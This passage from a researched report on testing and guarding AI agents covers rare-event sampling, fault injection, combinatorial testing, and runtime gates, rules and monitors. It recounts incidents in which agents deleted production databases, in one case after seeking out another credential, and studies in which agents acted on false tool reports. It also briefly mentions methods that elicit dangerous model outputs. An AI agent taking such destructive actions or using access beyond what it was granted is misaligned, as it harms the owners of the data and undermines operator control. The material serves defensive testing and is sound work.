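To estimate this, a tester starts 1,000 runs and keeps the roughly 100 that reach the first stage. The tester copies each of these ten times, lets the copies continue at random, and repeats the process for the remaining stages. In the ideal case, these roughly 6,000 partial runs give a standard error of about 23 percent. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million complete runs to match that.

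The difficulty is choosing the stages. For an agent like the one at PocketOS, the stages might be meeting an obstacle, looking for another credential, finding one, and preparing a delete command. If the agent can also delete the database without passing through these stages, the estimate will leave out that path. Copying a half-finished agent run also means copying its files and databases, because each copy may change them differently.

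*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that doesn't require a fixed series of stages. The software starts many answers to the same prompt and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the partial answers by a feature that may predict the event, such as the model's internal activations, and then continues about the same number from each group.

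For example, suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and 2 of them look dangerous. The software makes 50 answers from those 2 and keeps 50 from the other 98. Each dangerous-looking answer now has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each ordinary one has 0.98/50, or 0.0196, so the total is still 1. If 5 of the dangerous-looking answers end in the event and no others do, the event's estimated probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002.

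Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups, though a poor grouping makes the method less efficient. They report that the method was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling on several safety-related tasks, with both small and large models. Because all the text comes from the original model, a tester can also reuse the answers if the definition of the event changes. Answers from an altered model may be less useful for this, because the new definition may cover failures that the alteration didn't make common.

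But an estimate that is correct on average can still be wrong in any one run, as the example with the script showed. If nothing in a partial answer predicts the event, the software will often discard the answers that would have led to it, and the estimate can be zero. Iterative Unalignment can produce dangerous outputs that plain sampling would almost never reach, while Weighted Ensemble sampling depends on the original model to produce the first steps. Iterative Unalignment therefore probably works better when even the early steps are extremely rare, and Weighted Ensemble sampling when nobody can write a good training score.

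### Varying the input

All of these methods hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a failure. Other methods estimate how the risk varies from one input to the next.

Jones and colleagues first measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the request produces the bad behavior. Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests tends to include some with even higher ones. The researchers use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, to forecast how much higher those probabilities will be.

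The score is −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability. The method fits a straight line between this score and the logarithm of the number of requests, using the ten highest scores in the test, and then extends the line. Suppose the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

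In tests on Claude models from 2024, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, and the method underestimated the highest probability 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, underestimated it 72 percent of the time. Because Jones and colleagues' method fits a line to only ten points, an unlucky set of test requests can shift the forecast considerably.

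The forecast also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but do not test what happens when it is false. There is reason to expect the forecast to be less accurate then, because Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude. A missing file or a false tool reply also enters the text an agent reads, and it changes the situation much more than rewording does.

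Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how often very small models that always choose the most likely next token output a particular token on random inputs. The probabilities range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹. At such rates, searching through possible input texts often finds none that produce the target token, so it gives an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu instead fit a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and use splitting to move from typical activations toward ones that would produce the target token.

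This avoids many of the zeros, but the answer depends on how well the fitted distribution describes activations far from the ordinary ones. Parulekar and Liu also found that their method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, while a rival method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were much worse. Underestimates would be much worse for someone deciding whether an agent can safely delete production data.

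| Method | What varies | What the tester must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | The output, for a fixed request | Examples of the bad behavior |
| Score-guided rewriting (Dorman and colleagues) | The output, for a fixed prompt | A score that measures closeness to the event |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The output, for a fixed prompt | A score suitable for training, and access to the model's parameters |
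| Weighted Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | The output, for a fixed prompt | A useful way to group partial answers |
| Extreme-value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | The input | Test inputs from the same distribution as real ones |
| Splitting in activation space (Parulekar and Liu) | The input, with a fixed rule for choosing the output | A distribution of inputs, and access to activations |

### How often does the rare state occur?

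None of these methods estimates how often an unusual system state occurs. The first four can estimate the probability of a harmful action once the agent is in a particular state, the second factor in the earlier formula. The last two cover many inputs, but someone must first supply those inputs in realistic proportions. If no test input has an empty list in place of the list of protected databases, the forecast cannot account for that case.

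A precise estimate can be misleading if it covers only some of the conditions the agent will encounter. Suppose a tester shows that, with the protected list in place, the agent deletes a production database once in a billion tasks. The list is missing in 1 task in 10,000, and in those cases the agent deletes the database a fifth of the time. If no guard intervenes, the missing list leads to 20 deletions per million tasks, which is 20,000 times the rate the tester measured.

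Importance sampling could in principle cover the environment too. A simulator could remove the list in 1 task in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000 and give each of those runs a weight of 0.001. But to calculate that weight, the tester must already know that the list is missing in 1 task in 10,000. Removing the list on purpose lets the tester measure what the agent does without it, but the tester needs another source for how often the list is missing.

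The obvious source is the real system's logs. If the list was present in all of 100,000 logged tasks, the rule of three puts the rate of missing lists below 3 in 100,000, as long as people keep working as they did before. Reorganizing the company's folders could change the rate overnight. Logs also cover only the conditions someone thought to record, which at Tyler did not include the time between keystrokes.

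## How can testers create rare states before deployment?

A tester who needs to see a state that occurs in 1 task in 10,000 can create it, which takes fewer resources than waiting for it and is often safer. Zhou and colleagues point out that many faults in the messages between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by watching a live system. The methods for creating such states differ mainly in who or what chooses the states: a person, a table of combinations, a random generator or a search program.

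### Changing what a tool returns

In fault injection at the tool boundary, the tester puts a small program between the agent and its tools. The program passes most calls through unchanged, but on chosen calls it returns an error, delays the reply, or alters it. In the cloud example, it would return an empty list when the agent asks for the protected resources. The tester would run this on a copy of the company's account and count the runs in which the agent tries to delete a protected database.

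*ReliabilityBench* applies this method to 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It varies both the faults and the wording of each task, and agents attempt each task twice under every combination. A program then checks the final records, for example whether the cheapest flight is confirmed in Bob's name. The 1,280 runs used two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9 percent under normal conditions to 84.0 percent with both reworded tasks and faults.

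A further experiment tested fault types separately, but it had too few runs to rank them. Agents did worst with rate limits (a service refusing calls because it has received too many), succeeding in 75 of 80 runs, compared with 79 of 80 when the only fault was a timeout. The flight check would pass an agent that booked the right flight and then booked another by mistake, so a test for harmful actions has to inspect the rest of the system too.

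*AgentCheck* isolates the effect of a single tool reply. It runs the agent once with its real tools and records everything they return. It then repeats the task using the recorded replies, but changes one of them. Any call that doesn't match the recording goes to the real tool, so the other replies stay constant only until the agent does something new. The developer can add a fix and repeat the same fault to see whether the failure goes away.

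*AgentCheck* ran five agent setups through 120 scenarios, a third of which involved attacks rather than accidents. The setups passed between 77 and 105. The trials of fixes are more informative. With automatic retries, the weakest agent passed all 10 timeout scenarios, up from 3. With all the fixes on, it passed only 6. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the drop is a good reason to test fixes in combination. *AgentCheck* injects only one fault at a time, and it warns that a confirmed fix does not certify general safety.

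Faults can also enter between the model and the harness. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool that alters the model's output before the harness receives it, so the reply arrives late, empty, garbled or cut short. Of the tool's 65 settings, 48 apply one of six kinds of fault to either text or tool calls in one of four time patterns, 8 combine faults, and 9 control where in the run the fault occurs.

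The developers tested five agent systems with four models. One of the systems, MapCoder, passes work along a fixed line from planner to coder to debugger. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the faults cut MapCoder's success rate on a set of short programming problems by an average of 48.6 percentage points, while three other systems lost 18 to 24 points. The developers conclude that a system's architecture determines its robustness. MapCoder lost the most with every model, but EvoMAC lost the least of the four with Claude and the second most with each of the other models, which contradicts the developers' claim that the ranking of systems was identical with every model.

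A failed test may not reveal its cause, even when the tester planted the fault. AgentChaos reports that cutting replies short did the most damage, yet its diagnostic methods recognized this fault only 4.3 percent of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) collected 275 records of runs from five systems and removed signs that faults had been injected. Language models were poor at naming the fault and its location, though giving them a matching normal run helped with some faults.

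Testers may need more than one normal run to judge the effect of an injected fault. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a group of agents that write software together. The task took 48 seconds longer on average, with a median increase of about 14 seconds. The delay may have spread through later steps, but some of the difference could be ordinary variation, because agents can take different routes through the same task. Comparing several normal runs with each other would show how much the time varies without the delay.

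### What an adoption rate measures

Fault-injection studies often report an adoption rate, the share of runs in which the agent relied on the false information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why this rate is hard to interpret. The study tested five models on simulated airline and retail tasks, in 1,191 runs with faults. In one of its four faults, which resembles the earlier hotel example, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation, but the record stays the same. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again.

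In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, or 72 percent. That sounds as if agents usually ignore evidence. Adding up the results for the five models gives a different picture:

| When the agent saw contrary evidence | Runs | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the information | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterward | 27 | 27 |
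| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the report and eventually saw contrary evidence in 44 runs, but they saw it before first using the report in only 17 of them. Agents relied on the report in 30 percent of runs when they had the evidence in time, and in every run when they didn't. The 72 percent therefore mostly reflects how often agents failed to check.

Even the 30 percent is not a general rate for agents that have the evidence, because the agents chose whether to check, and two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek Flash, account for 54 of the 57 runs in the top row. Luna relied on the false report in only 1 of its 29 runs.

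Agents can accept two kinds of false tool results equally often and still need different repairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on the false reservation report in all 30 runs and never saw contrary evidence, so it needed a step that reads the record again. With another fault, the tool gave a return flight earlier than the outbound one. The models used the wrong date in all 149 runs, even though the evidence was in the tool's reply. A rule that compares the two dates would help there, but reading more records wouldn't.

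The rate also depends on the tool's interface. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted four of the models to read the reservation again, adoption rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115. A developer who tests two models with differently worded tools could easily mistake the effect of the wording for a difference between the models.

Grading only the end of a run also misses mistakes the agent made earlier. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end. A tester could count these runs as recoveries, although the agent had already used the report in a message or a tool call. If it had told a customer that the flight had changed, rejecting the report later in the run wouldn't correct that message.

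### Ten conditions in six tests

Many failures need more than one unusual condition. In the cloud example, the missing list does no harm unless a production database also has the wrong label. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Testing each combination ten times, to allow for randomness in the model's output, would take 10,240 runs.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests needed by covering every small group of conditions instead of every complete combination. This approach relies on a finding by the computer scientist Richard Kuhn and his coworkers. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that failures in a variety of fields came from combinations of relatively few conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a device from Kuhn's study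 of software failures that failed when its altitude setting was 0 meters and its flow was below 2.2 liters per minute, though either condition alone was harmless.

According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, one or two factors cause most failures. Failures that need three or more become rarer as the number of factors rises, and nearly all failures involve at most six. These data come from ordinary software, so they apply most directly to an agent's tools and harness. Nobody has shown that a language model's mistakes follow the same pattern.

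Six tests are enough to cover every pair of ten conditions:

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The protected list is missing | | yes | yes | yes | | |
| B. The credential reaches production | | yes | yes | | yes | |
| C. A delete call works but times out | | yes | yes | | | yes |
| D. A colleague edits a resource during the task | | yes | | yes | yes | |
| E. The inventory is a day old | | yes | | yes | | yes |
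| F. A production database has the label "temporary" | | yes | | | yes | yes |
| G. The disk is full | | | yes | yes | yes | |
| H. Another agent is using the account | | | yes | yes | | yes |
| I. The backup service is down | | | yes | | yes | yes |
| J. Nobody is available to answer questions | | | | yes | yes | yes |

Each condition is present in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two conditions have the same three. Any two sets of three tests chosen from five overlap, so every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair also occurs without the other. Both are absent in test 1. Together, the tests cover all four combinations of presence and absence for each of the 45 pairs.

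Test 2 combines A and F, the missing list and the wrong label, so it can expose the failure in the cloud example. If the agent instead asks a person before deleting anything doubtful and goes ahead only when nobody answers, the failure needs A, F and J, and no test contains all three. The same is true of 30 of the 120 possible groups of three. Covering every combination of present and absent conditions in every group of three takes 12 tests, or only 120 runs at ten runs each.

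A test can include a pair of conditions without the agent encountering both. If the timeout in test 2 makes the agent stop early, it never reaches the mislabeled database, and the test passes without trying the dangerous combination. Testers can reduce this problem by first trying each condition alone, then checking the logs of the combined tests to see which conditions the agent encountered.

The table also leaves out timing and order. Kuhn and colleagues say that covering small groups is equivalent to exhaustive testing only if the software's behavior doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014), a study of large data systems, found that order mattered in 88 percent of the failures that needed several events. Likewise, in the DataTalks.Club deletion, the old state file was dangerous because it arrived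 in the middle of a cleanup, and a column of yes-or-no conditions can't express that.

### Generating states and events at random

Stateful property-based testing varies order as well as conditions. The tester doesn't write individual tests, but describes the possible states and events and a property that should always hold, called an invariant. For the cloud agent, the procedure would be:

1. A generator creates a random account, with its databases, labels, files and credentials.
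2. It schedules random events, such as a colleague moving a file after the agent's third tool call.
3. The agent carries out its task in this simulated account.
4. A program checks the invariant, for example that no production record has disappeared.
5. If the invariant fails, the software removes events and simplifies the account piece by piece, keeping each change that still leads to the failure.

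The last step, called shrinking, removes unneeded events from a failing run and can reduce 30 events to two or three. This is harder with an agent than with ordinary software, because the failure may not recur even when its cause is still present. The testing tool will then wrongly treat the event it removed as essential. Repeating each test ten times makes this mistake much less likely, but trying to remove each of 30 events then takes 300 runs.

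Testers can often create rare states without running the model. In the cloud example, a generator could make thousands of calls to the tool that reads the protected list, with files present, missing, empty or unreadable, and check that the tool reports an error whenever it can't read the list. This test would probably find the defect within seconds.

Fuzzing is a related method that usually starts from existing inputs and changes them at random. Many fuzzers keep any input that makes the program run a new part of its code, then change that input further. This works for a harness or a tool, but a language model has no comparable set of code branches, so a fuzzer for agents could look for new sequences of tool calls instead. Sequences seem to matter. In *ChainFuzzer*, a study of deliberate attacks, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) found that 302 of 365 confirmed flaws required more than one tool.

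Random generation can produce combinations that testers did not think of, but only from the variables they chose to include. A generator that varied the delay between keystrokes could have found the eight-second fault at Tyler, while one that varied only the order of the keys would have missed it however long it ran.

An invariant such as "no production record disappears" can also raise a false alarm if the user asked the agent to delete a record, and it misses harm if the agent keeps every record but overwrites the prices. Testers can instead list the permitted changes for each task and flag any others, which catches more kinds of harm but takes more work.

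### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Most random test runs reach only states where nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. Aerospace researchers developed it to test aircraft collision-avoidance software.

The tester builds a simulator in which every disturbance has a probability. A search program chooses the disturbances in each run. Its score is higher if the run ends in failure or comes close, and lower if the disturbances were improbable, as measured by the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities. Over many runs, the program learns to find failures caused by relatively probable disturbances.

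Suppose the agent deletes a production database after three timeouts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The first path has a probability of 1 in a million, with a natural logarithm of about −13.8. The agent also deletes the database if the protected list is missing (1 in 10,000) and a label is wrong (1 in 20). The second path has a probability of 1 in 200,000, with a logarithm of about −12.2, so the search ranks it higher. A developer would probably want to fix it first because it is five times as likely.

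The search returns a likely path to failure, but thousands of less likely paths may together be more probable, so it doesn't give the total probability of failure. The result also depends on the probabilities the tester supplies, which are often guesses for rare states. If the guess for missing lists is a hundred times too low, the search will favor the timeouts.

The score for "close to failure" can also steer the search away from some failures. For a deletion, a tester might give points when the agent finds a powerful credential and more when it prepares a delete command. The search would then be good at finding failures like the one at PocketOS, but might miss cases where the agent deletes the wrong database in one step with its normal credential. Each trial also takes a full agent run, and the same disturbances can lead to different results, so the method works best for short tasks and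 simulators that need little compute.

### Testing the harness as ordinary software

The harness code that handles timed-out calls, crashed processes and full disks seldom runs, and older evidence suggests that it deserves more testing than it gets. Yuan and colleagues examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data. In 48 of the failures, most or all users lost service or data.

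Incorrect handling of non-fatal errors that the software had explicitly reported caused 92 percent of these catastrophic failures. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have found the fault in 58 percent of them. Some handlers were empty or only wrote to a log. Others shut down the whole cluster in response to a minor error, or contained a programmer's note that the work was unfinished. The tool in the cloud example has the same kind of defect, because it treats "file not found" as an empty list.

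The developers of these systems already tested them heavily, and some injected errors at random. But a random error reveals a bad handler only if it occurs at the right point, and 77 percent of the 198 failures needed more than one event. In one case, three routine events left a block of data without a backup copy. A user uploaded the block, and the system queued it for copying. The user then added to the block, which changed its version number on the storage machine but not in the queue. When a second machine started, the system requested a copy of the old version, and the first machine refused because the version numbers didn't match.

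Still, testers could recreate 90 percent of the failures with three or fewer events, and 98 percent with three or fewer machines. The sample excludes most configuration mistakes, which users tend to report elsewhere, so it provides little evidence about failures such as those caused by a credential with too many permissions.

Bernstein's *Chaos engineering* applies the same idea to an open-source program that coordinates several agents. Its tests check whether the program recovers after they stop an agent mid-task, remove a file from its working folder, fill the disk, or return the error a model provider sends when it has received too many requests.

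Deterministic simulation lets engineers repeat such tests exactly. They run the real harness code but replace the clock, network, disk and random numbers with simulated versions, all controlled by one starting number called a seed. Recorded or scripted outputs stand in for the model. The same seed always produces the same run, so an engineer can reproduce a failure and confirm that a fix works. The simulated clock can also skip waiting periods, so a one-hour timeout takes almost no time.

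For example, the simulator could crash the harness after it sends a payment but before it saves the result. On restarting, the harness might send the payment again. The test would check that each approved payment happens exactly once, and different seeds would move the crash to different points. Each case needs only one run, unlike in an experiment with a live model. The test can still miss the failure if no seed puts the crash between the payment and the save.

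Model checking avoids that problem by exploring every possible order of events in a simplified description of the system. In the DynamoDB outage, for example, the slow Enactor checked that its plan was the newest, then wrote it. The fast one checked its plan, wrote it and deleted old plans. These five steps can occur in ten orders. In two of them, the slow Enactor checks before the fast one writes, then writes just before the fast one deletes old plans, and the live plan is deleted with them.

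Those orders are very unlikely on real machines, because the slow Enactor has to pause for an unusually long time. A model checker doesn't take speed or likelihood into account, so it finds the two bad orders as easily as the eight others. But the number of possible orders grows quickly. Three programs with ten steps each can run in about 5.6 trillion orders. Model checkers reduce the work by detecting when different orders lead to the same state, but engineers usually still have to leave much of the detail out of the description they check. If they leave out the deletion of old plans, the checker will find nothing wrong.

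A language model is too complex to describe in this way, so engineers can let the simplified agent request any tool call at any moment. If the checker proves that the harness never runs a call after the user cancels it, the result holds whatever the model does, as long as the code matches the description. The proof doesn't show whether the calls that do run are sensible.

### States nobody thought to generate

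A simulator is based on its builder's beliefs about the real system, so running more tests in it won't reveal where those beliefs are wrong. Alexey Grigorev didn't know that AWS would delete his automatic backups along with the database. If he had built a simulated cloud before the accident, he would probably have left the backups in place, and the test would have shown a loss that was easy to undo. Someone who knew only Railway's website could have made a similar mistake by giving every deletion a 48-hour delay.

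Simulated tasks also tend to omit the parts of a system that are tedious to copy. *ReliabilityBench* lists outside services, authentication and live data among what its tasks lack. PocketOS lost its database because of a credential, so a test without authentication could not have included the cause. Testing against real services avoids some of these gaps but can cause real damage. *AgentCheck* recommends read-only servers or isolated copies.

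Incident reports are a source of states that nobody had imagined. To turn the DataTalks.Club deletion into a test, an engineer could create a small, disposable cloud account with a course platform and some duplicate resources. The agent starts removing the duplicates. After a few deletions, an archive containing the platform's state file appears, as it did in the real case. The agent fails the test if it tries to delete any part of the platform.

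The engineer should first run the original agent, if it is still available, to see whether the reconstruction causes the failure. The engineer can then change one detail at a time to learn which ones matter, for example by having the archive arrive before the cleanup or by giving the agent a list of the duplicates. Testing these variations also guards against a repair that is too narrow, such as an instruction that mentions only Terraform archives.

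Reproducing past failures takes good records. Yuan and colleagues found that short automated tests could reproduce 77 percent of the failures they studied, and that the logs contained every triggering event for 84 percent. A company that wants to learn from its own incidents needs to save the tool replies and their timing, the versions of the files involved, and what each credential could access.

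Iannillo and colleagues injected each kind of fault in proportion to the number of reports about it. That is reasonable for measuring performance under commonly reported faults, but poor for finding rare defects. Only one of the 13,824 reports behind the final mix described a wrong value that appeared once and then corrected itself, so the injector would almost never produce that fault. A tester looking for latent defects should give each kind of fault its own tests, even if few people have reported it.

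A test that once passed can also start failing when a company changes its model, tools or permissions. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends running fault-injection experiments on agent systems at least once a month, with written acceptance criteria. A monthly schedule suits slow changes in outside services, but a new model or credential is a reason to run the tests immediately, because either can make a previously harmless state dangerous.

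## What can a guard check before an agent's action runs?

Some dangerous states escape every test and first appear in real use. In the cloud example, the agent is about to delete a production database because the list of protected resources came back empty. Whether a guard stops the call depends on the information it has at that moment. The simplest guards use only the credential or the resource's name, while the most elaborate try to assess whether the action makes sense.

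| Guard | What it reads | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or sandbox | The credential, and the file, address or resource that a program wants to use | When the program tries to use it |
| Precondition inside a tool | The record that the tool is about to change | Just before the change |
| Gate | The tool's name, its arguments and current records | After the model proposes a call, before the tool starts |
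| Rule language | The same as a gate, plus earlier steps in the run | Before an action, after a change of state, or at the end of the task |
| Predictive monitor | A few yes-or-no facts about the current state | At every step, sometimes well before the harmful one |
| Judge | The proposed call, the conversation and a written policy | Before the tool starts, after an extra model call |
| Human approval | Whatever the request for approval shows, plus what the person already knows | Before the tool starts, once the person answers |

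### Permissions and sandboxes

A permission works without anyone having to understand the task or recognize the rare state. If the agent's credential reaches only the test account, the cloud provider rejects every deletion in the production account, whether the cause is an empty list, an old label or a bad guess by the model. But a permission can't distinguish between two resources that the same credential covers. The database in the example began as a test, so it may still be in the test account, where the narrow credential would allow the deletion.

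A sandbox confines a running program, for example to one folder. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual sandboxes suit agents badly. A sandbox around a whole tool server applies one fixed policy to every request, but publishing a file may be what one user wants and a serious leak for another. A virtual machine prevents damage outside it, but it also keeps the agent's useful changes inside.

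They propose a separate sandbox around each operation that affects the outside world:

1. The tool's developer wraps every such operation, such as writing a file, in a sandbox.
2. An analysis program examines the tool's code without running it. It lists the kinds of effect the code can have and whether a sandbox covers each one.
3. When the model requests a call, the harness compares this list with the user's policy and rejects the call if the tool has a forbidden effect outside a sandbox.
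4. During an allowed call, the sandbox checks the details, such as the file's actual path, just before the effect occurs.

The code analysis would be too strict by itself, because a tool that writes to any path it receives could in theory overwrite anything. The sandbox avoids this by checking only the path in the current call. The analysis also finds effects that the tool's description omits. In one example, a tool described as only writing a file also sends usage figures to another service.

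Adam and colleagues tried a prototype on one real tool server, where it found unprotected effects. The approach assumes someone has already written the right policy. It would also help less with a tool that manages cloud resources, because deleting a test database and deleting a production database both look like requests to the same provider.

### A precondition and a gate

A tool can also check the records itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) compares two tools from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The retail cancellation tool returns an error unless the order is still pending. The airline tool checks only that the reservation exists, then cancels it even if the airline's policy forbids this. The agent gets a normal reply and may tell the customer that nothing went wrong.

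A precondition inside the tool applies to every program that calls the tool. The tool can also lock the record, check it and change it in one step, so the check can't go out of date before the change is made, as it did in the DynamoDB outage. However, the tool usually has no access to the conversation, so it can't check whether the customer asked for the cancellation.

Developers often can't change a tool that someone else wrote, but they can put a gate in front of it. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function:

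g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The function changes nothing and calls no model. A simplified gate for airline cancellations could look like this:

```
gate(tool, args, db):
    if tool is not cancel_reservation:       allow
    r = db.reservation(args.reservation_id)
    if any flight in r has departed:         reject "trip has begun"
    if r.booked_at is under 24 hours ago:    allow
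    if r.fare permits cancellation:          allow
    if r has travel insurance:               allow
    otherwise:                               reject "not eligible"
```

Suppose a customer wants to cancel reservation K7 and mistakenly says that she booked it last night. The agent relies on her statement and proposes `cancel_reservation(reservation_id = "K7")`. The harness holds the call while the gate looks up K7. No flight has departed, so the second test doesn't reject the call. But she booked three days ago, the fare is non-refundable and she has no insurance, so the gate reaches the last line and rejects the call before the cancellation tool runs. The agent receives "not eligible" instead of a tool result and can explain the rule to the customer.

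In a similar benchmark task, the user gives a false booking time. In every setup that Reddy and colleagues report, agents with gates succeeded in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded in at most one of 16.

Such a gate can detect whenever the agent's beliefs differ from the current record, whether they came from a mistaken customer, an old document or a tool that falsely reported success. It can't check anything the database doesn't contain. For example, the airline's insurance covers only certain reasons for cancelling, and the reason appears only in what the customer says. The simplified gate therefore lets every insured customer cancel.

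### What four gates achieved

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline tasks, covering cancellations, baggage, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent had not read. They ran OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini five times on each of 50 tasks. Without gates, 78 percent of its failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error.

With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 percent. Blocking an action can help an agent succeed because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. After a forbidden cancellation the two no longer match, but if the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still take the correct action.

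The gain came mainly from tasks where the gates blocked something. On the 26 tasks where at least one gate fired, success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could easily be chance.

The stronger gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent with the same gates. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. The evidence is clearer that gpt-5.2 still proposed calls that the gates rejected, as it did in 43 of 250 runs.

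The researchers audited the gates by counting a block as wrong if the correct solution to the task contained the blocked call. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired. The baggage gate was right only 2 of 42 times, or 5 percent, so it mostly blocked changes that the agent should have made. Both gates are fixed rules that give the same answer every time, but that consistency doesn't make a rule correct.

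Reddy and colleagues attribute almost the whole gain to the cancellation gate, but their test supports this only weakly. When they removed that gate from a set of five, success fell by 2 points, compared with the 12.4 points that the four gates had added, perhaps because another gate blocked some of the same calls. The audit covered only blocked calls, so the gate's perfect score shows that it made no false rejections but doesn't measure how many forbidden calls it missed.

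Gates did not help where the tools already enforced their own rules. On eight retail tasks, the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, mostly because a badly written gate blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted. In a second benchmark, where bad calls generally produce errors, a gate that checked whether the requested tool existed never fired in 200 tasks.

The gain depends on how often the tasks lead an agent to break a rule. On eight airline tasks chosen for this kind of failure, the same gates added 30 points instead of 12.4. The researchers used the same 50 tasks to write and test the gates, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

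### Rules from a written policy

Writing gates by hand takes time, and company policies are usually in ordinary prose. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model once, to turn a policy into candidate rules. Ordinary software then checks and enforces those rules.

The checking was essential. The model turned the instruction to authenticate a customer before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated, so no conversation could have got past the first step. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in an experiment, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

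Some rules run as written but enforce the wrong policy. One rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when a company should send them. Researchers found the error by replaying old conversations through the rules. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. A developer can run the same check before release without running an agent again.

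A rule language gives people a standard way to write many rules. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, has three main parts: a trigger (the event that starts the check), a condition, and a response. One example concerns payments:

```
trigger  Transfer
check    not is_to_family_member
enforce  user_inspection
```

Under one rule, the software checks before any transfer whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. Its conditions can also refer to earlier steps. For example, after a household robot has filled a mug, a rule can stop it from pouring water onto a laptop.

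Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand that stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories. Without the rules, it had carried out up to 79 percent of the tasks in a category. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. But they wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test collections, so the result shows that their rule language can express known dangers, but not that the rules catch new ones. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a coding agent from a tenth of the cases, the rules caught 87 percent of the rest. Some of the failures involved sensitive files that resembled those in the examples but were not on the rule's list.

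### Predicting an unsafe state

Most rules trigger only when the harmful action is next. ProbGuard, the monitor behind the earlier example of a robot that leaves a stove unattended, tries to intervene sooner. It reduces each state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, which is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. At every step, it calculates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

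Suppose the stove is on and the robot is outside. At each step the robot returns with probability 0.5, stays outside safely with probability 0.3, and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.2. Ignoring any later trips, the probability that it exceeds the limit before returning is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The probability of staying safe is therefore about 0.71, so a monitor that requires at least 0.9 would intervene and one that requires 0.7 would not.

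Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun tested the monitor on simulated household tasks:

| Setting | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

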